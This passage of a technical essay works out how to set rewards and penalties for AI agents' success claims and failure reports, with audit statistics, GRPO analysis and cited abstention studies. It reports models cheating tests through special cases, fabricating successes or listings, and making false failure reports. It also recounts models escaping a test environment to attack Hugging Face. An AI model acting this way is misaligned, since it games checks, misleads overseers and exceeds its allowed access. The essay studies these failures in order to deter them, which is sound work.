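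Training has a similar gap when an attempt ends in a crash, a timeout or a message that the grader can't read. If such an attempt scores 0, an agent that expects a false claim to score −3.4 on average can avoid that penalty by never producing a readable claim. The developer can instead score these endings by what they cost. If a run with no report leaves the coding team $300 worse off than if it had never assigned the task, the run should score about −0.18 when *h* is 0, slightly below an honest failure report. Chen's proof concerns a company that knowingly chooses its model, and it holds the agent's intended actions fixed, so it supports this advice only by analogy.

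*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace where language models write the product listings. The platform never learns which listings are false. It sees only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Under competitive pressure, the models made up product features in 63–80% of listings even though they had been told to be honest.

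Their penalty lowers a seller's reputation only when complaints exceed the level that an honest seller would attract. It also grows with the seller's reputation, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less. This is the harm-over-detection rule with a detection rate that depends on the seller. The researchers had to assume how fast detection falls as reputation rises, because they couldn't measure it from complaints alone. Honesty also depended on a prompt that told the model to reflect after its reputation dropped. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction.

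Ignoring complaints below a set level is an alternative to raising *S*. It suits a retailer that monitors thousands of refund messages a month, because the method requires a complaint rate to compare with the expected one. It is less useful in training, where each attempt gets its own score and a false flag looks the same as a correct one. It also lets an agent make a few false claims, as long as complaints stay below the set level.

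### Estimating *d* and *f* from an audit

To estimate the two rates, the coding team can run its training grader on the 430 success claims from its audit. Suppose it gets these counts:

| | Grader flags the claim | Grader passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 24 | 16 |
| Claim is true | 8 | 382 |

The catch rate is 24/40, or 60%, and the false-flag rate is 8/390, or 2.1%. The team must audit passed claims as well as flagged ones, because checking only the 32 flagged claims would reveal 24 fakes but not the 16 that the grader missed.

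Even with 430 audited claims, the catch rate is uncertain because only 40 were false. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%, which corresponds to penalties from 9.0 down to 5.0. If the team uses a penalty of 6.4, the claim threshold will be 69% if the true catch rate is 45%, or 82% if it is 74%, instead of 77%. The false-flag rate is known much more precisely, with an interval from 1% to 4%.

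The penalty is even harder to set when the catch rate is low. If the grader had caught 4 of the 40 fakes, the interval for its catch rate would run from 4% to 23%, and the penalty could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 200. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when a judge's verdicts are used to estimate how often a model is right. That calculation also divides by Youden's index, so its confidence intervals widen sharply as the index approaches zero.

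The corrected false-claim rate is (*share flagged* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). The grader flagged 7.4% of the 430 claims, which the formula corrects to 9.3%, the rate the audit found. With too few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct the rate at which recommended films weren't in the catalog. One of the judge's two error rates was estimated from 3 examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

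In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a method for deciding how many labels to collect. In one example, a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. About 200 human labels, half from each group, narrow the interval for the model's accuracy to ten percentage points. They recommend starting with about 10 labels from each group, then collecting more from the group that contributes most of the uncertainty, which for the coding team is clearly the false claims.

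Estimating the grader's catch rate to within seven percentage points takes about 190 false claims. At a false-claim rate of 9.3%, the team would have to audit about 2,000 randomly sampled success claims to find that many. It can collect false claims faster from tasks that it knows to be impossible, where any unqualified claim of success is false. These may be unusually easy for the grader to catch, so the team should compare the grader's catch rate on them with its rate on the 40 natural examples.

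A grader may raise few flags even when false claims are common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge monitoring agents that handle customer transactions detected only about a fifth of the problem patterns. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, which left the true rate of defects unknown. The paper estimates that if such a judge flagged one conversation turn in ten, the true rate might be 29–56%. This range is rough because the catch rate was measured on patterns, while the flags apply to single turns.

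### A judge that caught every cheat

Better graders exist. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models on coding tasks with an altered test that no solution following the instructions could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). Each time a model cheated, it had added a special case to its code that returned the wrong answer the altered test required.

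Ghosh then gave a model judge, also Sonnet 5.5, the records of 55 cheats and 202 honest passes on unaltered tasks. The judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 honest runs. Fixed rules that looked for signs such as edited test files or copied test values also flagged 5 honest runs, but caught only 27 cheats. In three of the runs the judge flagged, the agent had adjusted its code to fit a supposedly normal task whose test contradicted its instructions, and in the other two it had tried to install software from the internet, so these flags were not simply errors.

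The agents rarely volunteered what they had done. Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know". The agents named the special case in all 55 reports. A judge that read only these reports also caught every cheat.

Advani's judges, by contrast, separated false successes from true ones little better than chance, most likely because the faults were harder to find. In Advani's false successes, the closing message admitted nothing, and the fault was often an omission, such as a refund that the agent never issued. In Truthgate, the special case was in the code, and the reports pointed it out. Ghosh's judge was also a newer model, and its comparison was easier because the cheats came from tasks with a contradictory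 test, while nearly all the honest runs came from tasks without one.

The judge did not depend entirely on confessions. It again caught every cheat in a test of 140 scripted ones, including some with disguised code and 20 with a note falsely describing the cheat as an honest fix. It also flagged none of the 20 harmless runs made to look suspicious. But Ghosh wrote those disguises by hand, and all the tasks involved a single short function.

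The easiest lesson for a developer to apply is to ask for a report at the end of every training attempt and give the judge the code and test results along with it. An audit should also use the same instructions as the training it is meant to inform, because adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case tests cut its cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to 1.

If the coding team's grader matched this judge, with a catch rate of 100% and a false-flag rate of 2.5%, a passed claim would earn 1.11 and a flagged one −3.4. Because the sample is small, the catch rate could be as low as 93%, but that would raise the penalty only to 3.7, a much smaller adjustment than the uncertainty in ρ. However, all 55 agents admitted their cheat when asked, so the catch rate measures how well the judge finds bad code that the agent is willing to disclose. The team would need to test its grader on its own sample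 of reports that hide the failure before relying on a catch rate this high.

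## Setting the reward for an honest failure report

So far the coding team has mostly scored an honest failure report at 0. Raising this score, *h*, lets a smaller penalty deter faking, but if *h* is too close to 1, an agent can get more reward by reporting failure than by doing work it is capable of.

The reward for an honest failure report can cover more than admitting failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

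### How the reward and the penalty substitute for each other

An agent that knows its work is fake earns 1 if the grader misses the fake and −*P* if the grader catches it, for an average of (1 − *d*) − *dP*. Reporting failure pays more when this average is below *h*, which requires

*P* > (1 − *d* − *h*)/*d*.

| Catch rate, *d* | Minimum penalty if *h* = 0 | If *h* = 0.5 | If *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
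| 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

A zero in the table means that any penalty is enough, or that the agent has no reason to fake even without one. Adding 0.1 to *h* lowers the minimum penalty by 0.1/*d*, which is 1 point at a catch rate of 10% but 0.11 at 90%. A high *h* is therefore most tempting to a developer with a poor grader.

These minimum penalties deter claims of success that the agent knows are false, but they do not reflect the principal's loss, so an agent that is unsure will still claim success too readily. To reflect the coding team's loss at a catch rate of 10%, with no false flags, the penalty has to be 43 when *h* is 0, 21 when *h* is 0.5 and 3.4 when *h* is 0.9.

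The drop from 43 to 3.4 comes from shrinking the whole scale. With *h* at 0.9, finished work scores only 0.1 more than a failure report, and a false claim averages 0.34 less. The ratio of the two gaps is still 3.4. The noise in the scores shrinks by the same factor as the gaps, so training gets no clearer signal. If the developer adjusted every other score to match, the choice of *h* would not affect which action scores best. The choice matters in practice because developers often leave some scores fixed, such as a deduction for long attempts or a score of 0 for a crash.

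### When giving up pays more than trying

Suppose that an attempt costs the agent *e* points of effort and succeeds with probability *p*. If the agent tries and fails, it can still admit failure and collect *h*. Trying then averages *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *e*, while giving up at once earns *h*. Trying pays only when

*p* > *e*/(1 − *h*).

If trying lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 5% if *h* is 0, 10% if *h* is 0.5, and 50% if *h* is 0.9. If an attempt costs the coding team $55 and finished work is worth $1,100 more than a failure report, the team wants the agent to try whenever that chance is above 5%. An agent that gives up on a job it had a 40% chance of finishing costs the team $385 on average.

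Real training rewards include deductions of this kind. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a scheme for training tool-using agents to recover from problems, deducts 0.02 from the completion reward for each step after the twelfth, down to a floor of 0.3. It gives no reward for correctly abstaining, so an agent that gives up on a solvable task forfeits the completion reward. If a developer added an honest-failure reward of 0.7 to this scheme, the agent would earn more by giving up than by finishing any task that takes more than 27 steps, even if it were certain to succeed.

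The developer can avoid this by converting the cost of effort from dollars to points, as with checks. The deduction for a $55 attempt is then only 0.005 points when *h* is 0.9, and the agent's threshold for trying stays at 5%.

Even a correctly set penalty for effort can make an agent give up too early in training, because the formula uses the agent's current chance of success. An agent that finishes 4% of a certain type of job today might finish half of them after more practice, but it gets no practice on jobs it declines. The team may therefore want to penalize effort less in training than would be correct in deployment.

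### False failure reports

A coding agent makes a false failure report when it writes "the test suite cannot run on this machine" without trying to run it. A refund agent does the same when it hands a shopper to a person even though its own tools would have worked. Each needless handoff costs the retailer up to $22, the difference in value between a finished refund and an honest failure report. A false success claim often comes to light when something breaks, but a false failure report breaks nothing and can look like caution.

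False failure reports currently seem to be rare. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave language-model agents planning problems, some of which had no solution. The agents wrongly declared that no plan existed in only 1 of 1,440 episodes on solvable problems. They erred far more often on unsolvable problems, which they recognised as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). These results are a reason to reward admissions of failure, but they are weak evidence that false failure reports will stay rare once a developer rewards such admissions.

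To prevent false reports of failure, somebody has to check some of the failure reports. Suppose the developer checks a share *c* of them and gives 0 to any that turn out to be false. An agent that knows it can do a job earns 1 − *e* by doing it and averages (1 − *c*)*h* by falsely reporting failure. If the effort *e* is 0.2 and the reward *h* for reporting failure is 0.9, the agent earns 0.8 by working, and a false report earns more unless the developer checks at least 11% of reports. If *h* is 0.5, the agent has no reason to lie about such a job even without checks. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) likewise finds in a formal model that the share to check is largest where honest work takes the most effort.

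The check has to test the claims in the failure report. Rerunning the task shows only whether it could have been finished, and an agent may honestly try and fail at a solvable task. If the grader withholds *h* from that agent, the average reward for honesty falls and faking becomes more attractive. The grader can use the log to confirm "I ran the tests and they crashed on startup", which can be true of a solvable task, and can check "The tests cannot run on this machine" by trying to run them. For refunds, the person who takes over the conversation can try the agent's tools and record whether they work.

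Pairs of tasks make these checks easier. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores agents jointly on tasks where they should act and matching tasks where they should hold back, so an agent can't do well by always abstaining. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built impossible tasks by taking tasks that three strong models had solved and removing the tools all three had used. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that 95% were impossible. A developer could train on both versions, giving a reward of *h* for reporting the missing tool on the altered task and nothing for the same report on the original. The developer would need to remove the other 5%, because the grader would reward a false report on those tasks.

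### Lessons from laws that reward confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask how leniently the law should treat people who turn themselves in. In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them and fines the offenders it finds. Suppose it examines one factory in four and fines polluters $4,000, so a polluter expects to pay $1,000. The authority can then offer anyone who confesses a fine of $1,000 or slightly less, with no examination. Every polluter does at least as well by confessing, but pollution is no more attractive than before because its expected cost is essentially the same.

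The first advantage is that the authority examines fewer factories. If 200 of 1,000 factories pollute and confess, it examines a quarter of the remaining 800, which is 200 examinations instead of 250. The second is that polluters pay a known amount instead of risking a $4,000 fine, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

Both advantages carry over to an agent. When the agent admits failure, the grader doesn't have to look for a hidden fake. Training is also less noisy, because an admission earns a fixed score while the score for a false claim varies widely. Kaplow and Shavell's rule corresponds to setting *h* at, or just above, the average score of a known fake, which is the deterrence condition solved for *h* instead of *P*. They also find that mistakes in examinations make self-reporting relatively more valuable, because the authority has to examine more people to deter the same number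 of offenders. Similarly, *h* does more to deter an agent from faking when the grader is poor.

The analogy doesn't hold when the agent doesn't know whether it has failed. The people in the model know what they did, so a small advantage for confessing is enough. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real offenders may not know. For example, a firm may be unaware that it is using a regulated chemical. When an agent has only partial evidence of whether it failed, the penalty has to rise with the loss.

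The model also has no false confessions to the harmful act, because confessing costs money and an innocent person gains nothing by it. The authority can therefore accept a confession to the worst offence without checking it. A developer can't accept a report of complete failure without checking it, because an agent can get more reward for reporting failure than for working.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend checking confessions to lesser offences, since a factory might admit a small spill to hide a large one. An agent could similarly admit that one test is unreliable to hide that it ran none of them. In their model, the authority examines people who admit a lesser offence less often than people who admit nothing, which suggests checking partial reports less often than claims of complete success.

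*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies a situation closer to an agent's. A manager works on a project, learns privately how likely it is to succeed, and can warn the employer, who may then cancel it. The best contract pays most for success, least for a failure without warning, and an amount in between for a warning that leads to cancellation. If the bonus is 1 for success and 0 for a failure without warning, the bonus for a warning equals the chance of success below which the employer cancels.

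Cancelling a project on its manager's warning weakens the link between effort and pay. A manager who did little work can give the same warning as one who was unlucky, and once the project stops, nobody learns how it would have turned out. The employer therefore does best by committing in advance to continue some projects that it expects to lose money.

An agent that stops early destroys the same evidence, but a developer can recover some of it by rerunning the task. Levitt and Snyder mention a similar remedy, in which the employer lets a small random share of unpromising projects continue and pays a very large bonus if one succeeds. Their contract is less suitable for a coding agent, though, because it pays nothing extra for a failure that the manager did not warn about. If the agent discovers on the third day that its fix doesn't work, an honest report still has to earn something, or faking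 success becomes more attractive.

### Choosing *h*

Some methods choose the reward for abstaining by its effect on behaviour. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward for stopping as a dial for how often a model abstains, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward on the model's estimated chance of success and lowers it when the model refuses too often. Neither method by itself tells a principal how much abstaining is worth paying for. A principal that has estimated its losses can work that out:

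1. Score finished work at 1 and a run that ends without a usable report at 0. Place an early, accurate failure report between them according to its value to the principal. This gives *h*.
2. Calculate the penalty that tracks the loss, corrected for the grader's errors, and check that it is above the minimum for deterrence.
3. Check that *e*/(1 − *h*) is no higher than the chance of success at which the principal wants the agent to try.
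4. If the limits conflict, improve the grader or remove unsolvable tasks before raising *h*.

For most principals, an early failure report is worth more than a late one mainly because somebody can start on the problem sooner. It also saves some computing. Cheng and colleagues told nine models to stop if a task was impossible with the tools provided. The models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks, and those runs used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the runs that stopped. The two groups of runs covered different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. The saving was only a few thousand tokens per task, which is worth far less than a developer's time.

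The limits in steps 2 and 3 can leave no acceptable value of *h*. Suppose the grader catches 10% of fakes and training becomes unstable with penalties above 3. To deter faking, *h* must then be above 0.6. But if effort costs a fixed 0.05 and the principal wants the agent to try whenever its chance of success is above 10%, *h* can be at most 0.5. Doubling the catch rate to 20% lowers the first limit to 0.2, so values of *h* above 0.2 and up to 0.5 satisfy both limits.

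Removing unsolvable tasks also helps. If a task has a missing file or contradictory tests, the agent can earn reward only by honestly reporting failure, which earns *h*, or by faking success without being caught, so every such task is a chance for training to reinforce faking. The developer should still keep some tasks it has deliberately made impossible, because it can catch nearly every fake on them and doesn't need a high *h*.

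### The coding case

The coding team estimates that, compared with a run with no report, finished work is worth $1,300 more and an honest failure report is worth $200 more, so *h* is 200/1,300, or about 0.15.

With the loss ratio of 3.4 and the grader from the audit, which catches 60% of fakes, a passed claim should score 1.13 and a flagged one −5.3. At these scores, a penalty of about 0.5 would be enough to deter faking, so the penalty of 5.3 leaves the agent no reason to fake. A claim the agent knows is false averages −2.7, compared with 0.15 for admitting failure.

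The agent loses 0.04 points for a $55 attempt and should try whenever its chance of success is above 5%, as the team wants. If the training software instead deducts a fixed 0.05 points per attempt, the threshold rises only to 6%.

The team's estimate that an honest failure report costs it $100 assumes the report arrives early. If a report after three days leaves the team $180 worse off, it should score 0.09 instead of 0.15. An agent deciding whether to spend three days on a job then risks the delay as well as the $55, so it should continue only if its chance of success is above 11%, which is also the team's break-even point.

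The team then needs a starting rate for false failure reports. Its audit of 500 tasks found no finished work reported as a failure, but the agent might have given up too soon on some of the 45 jobs it reported as failures. Suppose the team reruns those jobs, compares each stated obstacle with the log, and finds that two obstacles did not exist. The starting rate is then 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 15%. The team should repeat the check during training and, if the rate rises clearly above that range, check more reports or lower *h*.

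If the grader caught only 10% of fakes, the same method would give 1.9 for a passed claim and −45 for a flagged one. The team could lower the penalty to 4.4 by raising *h* to 0.9, but a fixed effort charge of 0.05 would then make the agent abandon any job it had less than a 50% chance of finishing. Raising *h* also wouldn't make the scores easier to learn from, because the noise and the gaps would shrink together. Raising the catch rate to 60% reduces the noise relative to the gaps and lowers the penalty to 5.3 with *h* still at 0.15.

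## Training with three-way rewards

The coding team has settled on three scores: 1.13 for a success claim that the grader passes, 0.15 for an honest failure report and −5.3 for a success claim that the grader flags. GRPO, the algorithm used in all the experiments described below, rescales these scores within each group of attempts, which can undo the effect of a carefully chosen penalty.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

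GRPO compares a group of attempts, often eight, at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits each update and usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group of attempts. With pass-or-fail scoring, this happens whenever all the attempts pass or all fail. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) cites this as its reason for awarding partial credit. In *Bench2Robust*, 38% of the training tasks would have produced no variation in reward without partial credit.

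A three-way reward also lets the algorithm compare attempts in groups where none succeeds. But an honest failure report earns the highest reward in those groups, so the update can only favor admitting failure.

### When the size of the penalty cancels out

Suppose that eight attempts at an impossible task produce five honest failure reports and three false claims of success, and the grader catches all three. Each honest report has an advantage of 0.77 and each false claim has an advantage of −1.29, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 50. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two scores, just as it cancels dollar weights.

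The size of the penalty matters when a group has three different scores, but not in the way a developer would want. Suppose a group contains two successes, three honest failure reports and three false claims of success that were caught, with *h* at 0.

| | *P* = 1 | *P* = 3.4 | *P* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each success | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Advantage of each honest failure report | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
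| Advantage of each caught fake | −1.12 | −1.26 | −1.29 |
| Gap between success and honest failure | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Total push toward success | 2.88 | 2.15 | 1.81 |
| Total push toward honest failure | 0.48 | 1.64 | 2.05 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 hardly changes how strongly training discourages false claims of success. It mainly shrinks the advantage of success over an honest failure report, from 1.28 to 0.22. Above a penalty of 6, training reinforces the three honest reports, taken together, more than the two successes, so the agent learns to admit failure faster than it learns to do the task.

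This stops once the false claims of success are gone. In a group with two successes and six honest reports, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each honest report has −0.58. But by then, successes may be too rare for the agent to learn from them.

### What the division does to the claim threshold

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how sure the agent must be before it claims success. With a perfect grader, *h* at 0 and a penalty of 3.4, it should need to be 77% sure. Suppose that four attempts in a group of eight claim success on equally uncertain evidence and the other four report failure. The normalized rewards for the four claims add up to 4 if all the claims are true and −4 if all are false. Training therefore encourages claims in the first case as strongly as it discourages them in the second, even though the penalty for a false claim is 3.4 times the reward for a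 true one.

Averaged over all possible outcomes, the training updates for and against claiming success balance when a claim is about 67% likely to be true. The agent would therefore learn to make claims that lose the team money. A penalty of 9 raises the balance point to only about 72% instead of the correct 90%, and no penalty can raise it above about 75%. If only one attempt in the group claims success, the balance point is 50% whatever the penalty. Larger groups reduce the distortion because their standard deviations vary less from one group to the next.

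Leaving out the division restores the 77% threshold and keeps the gap between success and honest failure at 1 point, whatever the penalty. It also makes updates larger and noisier. At a penalty of 9, the mixed group's advantages become 4.1, 3.1 and −5.9. A developer can control their size by dividing every group's advantages by the same number, such as the standard deviation over a large batch of tasks, which doesn't change how much one group counts relative to another.

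Clipping the scores is riskier. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims with the help of visual tools, restricts its penalty for malformed tool calls to a fixed range. That is harmless for a penalty that only has to discourage bad formatting. But if the coding team clipped its score of −5.3 to −3, the claim threshold would fall from 77% to 63%. The team should shrink all three scores by the same factor instead. (GRPO's own clipping limits the change in an attempt's probability and leaves its score alone.)

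Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can make tiny differences in score have a large effect on training. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains a model for planning and scheduling problems, gives 0 to a program that runs but returns the wrong number, −0.1 if the program's optimization model is infeasible or there is no code to extract, and −0.15 for a basic syntax error. These small gaps let the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails. A group split evenly between scores of 0 and −0.1 has advantages of 1 and −1, the same as a group split evenly between success and failure. A small reward for declining has the same effect in any group without a right answer.

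### Three-way rewards for answering questions

Most experiments with three-way rewards have trained models to answer factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward schemes on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both schemes gave +1 for a right answer. The first gave −1 for anything else, while the second gave 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets.

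When Llama could consult retrieved documents, the model trained with the two-way reward answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly, averaged over the four sets. Training with the three-way reward instead lowered these figures to 44.4% and 18.8%, so accuracy fell by about 8 points and errors by about 29. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

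The effect carried over to grade-school math, which was not part of the training. Llama's accuracy there rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

The researchers also varied the reward for declining. They concluded that 0 works best, because a reward of −0.5 led to more wrong answers and a reward of 0.5 to too much declining. However, they ranked the results by accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers, which implies a loss ratio of 1. Above a ratio of about 1.7, a reward of 0.5 scores better.

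*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more values on multiple-choice medical questions, again with −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, and without the option to decline, Granite 3.3 2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 67.5%. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers after training. Each result comes from only about 100 test questions, so it could be off by around ten percentage points.

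| Reward for declining | Claim threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold explains Granite's apparent breakdown. Its accuracy of about 47% was above the threshold in the first two rows and below it in the last two. A model that can't tell which questions it will get right should answer all of them when its accuracy is above the threshold and none when it is below, and Granite came close to doing that. Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold in every row, and it kept answering most questions. A developer can therefore predict some of this behavior before training by comparing the model's current success rate with the threshold that the rewards imply.

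### Collapse into abstention

A model can also stop answering even when its chance of being right is above the threshold. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama and Qwen models as Wei and colleagues, with the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1, but on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Llama's accuracy dropped early in training as it declined more and more questions. In a run with 64 questions per batch, it soon declined every question. Every attempt then scored 0, so all the advantages were zero and training could not make it start answering again.

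To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sorted groups of eight answers by what they contained. Among the groups that affect how often a model declines, the largest category had only wrong answers and refusals. In such a group, declining has a positive advantage whenever it scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer, and a reward of −0.9 for declining would give it the same advantage as a reward of 0. Early in training, when right answers are rare, these groups outweigh the ones that would teach the model to answer.

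The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Wei and colleagues' main result, Llama had documents to consult and could already answer about half of the CRAG questions correctly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it answered from memory and got 38.7% right, well below the 50% threshold, so some increase in abstention was to be expected. But the three-way reward also gave up accuracy that Llama could have gained from training, since its accuracy rose to 56.3% with a simple reward for right answers and fell to 34.9% with the three-way reward.

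Their remedy, KARL, bases the reward for declining on whether any of the group's eight answers is right. Declining earns +1 if none is right and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. For the first half of training, half of the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns when to decline. After training, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and declined 40.6%.

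Both stages were necessary. Without the first, accuracy was only 36.0%. When the first stage used the ordinary reward on every question, the model stopped declining to answer and never started again, because it produced no refusals for the second stage to reward. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar, labelling questions as unknown before training if 256 attempts produced no right answer. This made their three-way reward perform worse, probably because the labels went out of date as the model learned. KARL avoids this by reassessing each question from the current group.

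A developer shouldn't use KARL's rewards unchanged to train an agent that carries out tasks. A model that declines a question has chosen not to try, whereas an agent often reports failure after a real attempt. Suppose one of eight attempts at a bug fix succeeds. KARL would give −1 to a truthful failure report from any of the other seven, the same as for a false claim of success that is caught, while an undetected false claim would score +1. That would restore the flaw of pass-or-fail rewards on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds. A safer version would keep the penalty for false claims in every group of attempts and vary only the bonus for reporting failure.

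### Tests on agents with tools

In the closest tests on agents, models search Wikipedia to answer questions that take several steps. Like a coding agent, such a model can improve its chances by working harder, but a wrong answer is still simpler than a false report about work.

*To Answer or to Abstain* shows that even a small reward for declining can cause a collapse. It trained Qwen2.5 7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. The agent got 49% of the questions right when declining earned 0, but declined 99.9% of them when it earned 0.05. At 0.05, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, so the agent should have answered nearly everything. But declining is easier to learn than searching well, and in groups without a right answer, normalizing rewards within each group turned the 0.05 into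 a full-sized advantage.

The collapse did not happen when the agent had first learned from 5,000 examples of good searches by a stronger model. It then still answered more than half of the questions, even with a reward of 0.8 for declining. Because it already succeeded often, most groups contained correct answers to compare with the refusals.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a milder collapse with Qwen2.5 3B. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", the agent gave that answer 53.1% of the time and its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 45.1% under an ordinary reward for right answers. The researchers then gave the 0.5 only when every attempt in the group failed. Early in training, they also withheld it unless fewer than 5% of answers were "I don't know", and they lifted this restriction once accuracy on a set of test questions had not improved for five steps. Accuracy recovered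 to 44.8%, and the agent said "I don't know" 16.8% of the time. Without the early restriction and a related rule about varied answers, it said "I don't know" 35.2% of the time and accuracy fell to 37.8%.

These remedies all recover accuracy, but by letting through more wrong answers. In the next table, each experiment's score is the share of right answers minus ρ times the share of wrong ones, which is how a principal would score it. Declining every question would score 0.

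| Model and task | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Net score, ρ = 1 | Net score, ρ = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B with retrieved documents | −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −33.8 |
| | 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −9.4 |
| | 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | −3.2 |
| Llama 8B from memory | 0 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 23.4 | −4.2 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −14.1 |
| Qwen 3B with search | 0.5 | 30.6% | 16.3% | 14.3 | −24.8 |
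| | 0.5, late and only in failed groups | 44.8% | 38.4% | 6.4 | −85.8 |
| Qwen 7B with search, after examples | 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 29.3 | −2.6 |
| | Adjusted to the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 25.0 | −42.0 |

At the coding team's loss ratio of 3.4, the more cautious model does better in every comparison. In both search experiments, it does better even at a loss ratio of 1. The papers rank their remedies higher because their reliability measures penalize wrong answers less. The remedies can still help elsewhere. On biomedical questions, KARL raised right answers by 18.7 points over the fixed reward and wrong answers by only 5.5 points, so the two methods break even at a loss ratio of 3.4.

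The net score at the principal's own loss ratio is therefore a better test for collapse than accuracy, which can fall without collapse. At the coding team's loss ratio, none of these models had a higher net score than a model that declined everything, although these models are far weaker than current agents.

### What developers publish about their own training

Published training recipes for agents often omit a reward for honestly reporting failure. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, gives its coding agent a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It also removes tasks that the model never solves, which leaves the agent little practice at reporting failure. *Bench2Robust* also gives no reward for stopping, but it keeps unsolvable tasks in training. It attributes the agent's willingness to stop to its recovery rules and to experience with these tasks.

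*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) uses a reward that favors a wrong answer over no answer. The agent earns 0.2 for a wrong answer if it marks the task complete and fills in the answer field, and −0.2 for any other ending, such as a timeout or a missing answer. This is meant to teach the agent to finish in the right format, but an agent that can't solve the task scores 0.4 more by submitting a guess than by leaving the field empty.

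In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the coverage of its graders that reward models for stopping safely. The month before, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes of the incident. The agents were taking a security test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate the attack. This is a good reason to give agents a way to stop, but it is little help in deciding how large the reward for stopping should be. OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward values, the penalty for a false claim or the share of impossible tasks in training, so other developers can't copy its settings or compare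 them with the experiments above.

### Settings to try, in order

The coding team should first replace division by the group's standard deviation with division by a constant. It should also use groups of at least eight. KARL did much worse with groups of four than with groups of eight, and no better with 16. With groups of four, a solvable question more often produced no right answer by chance.

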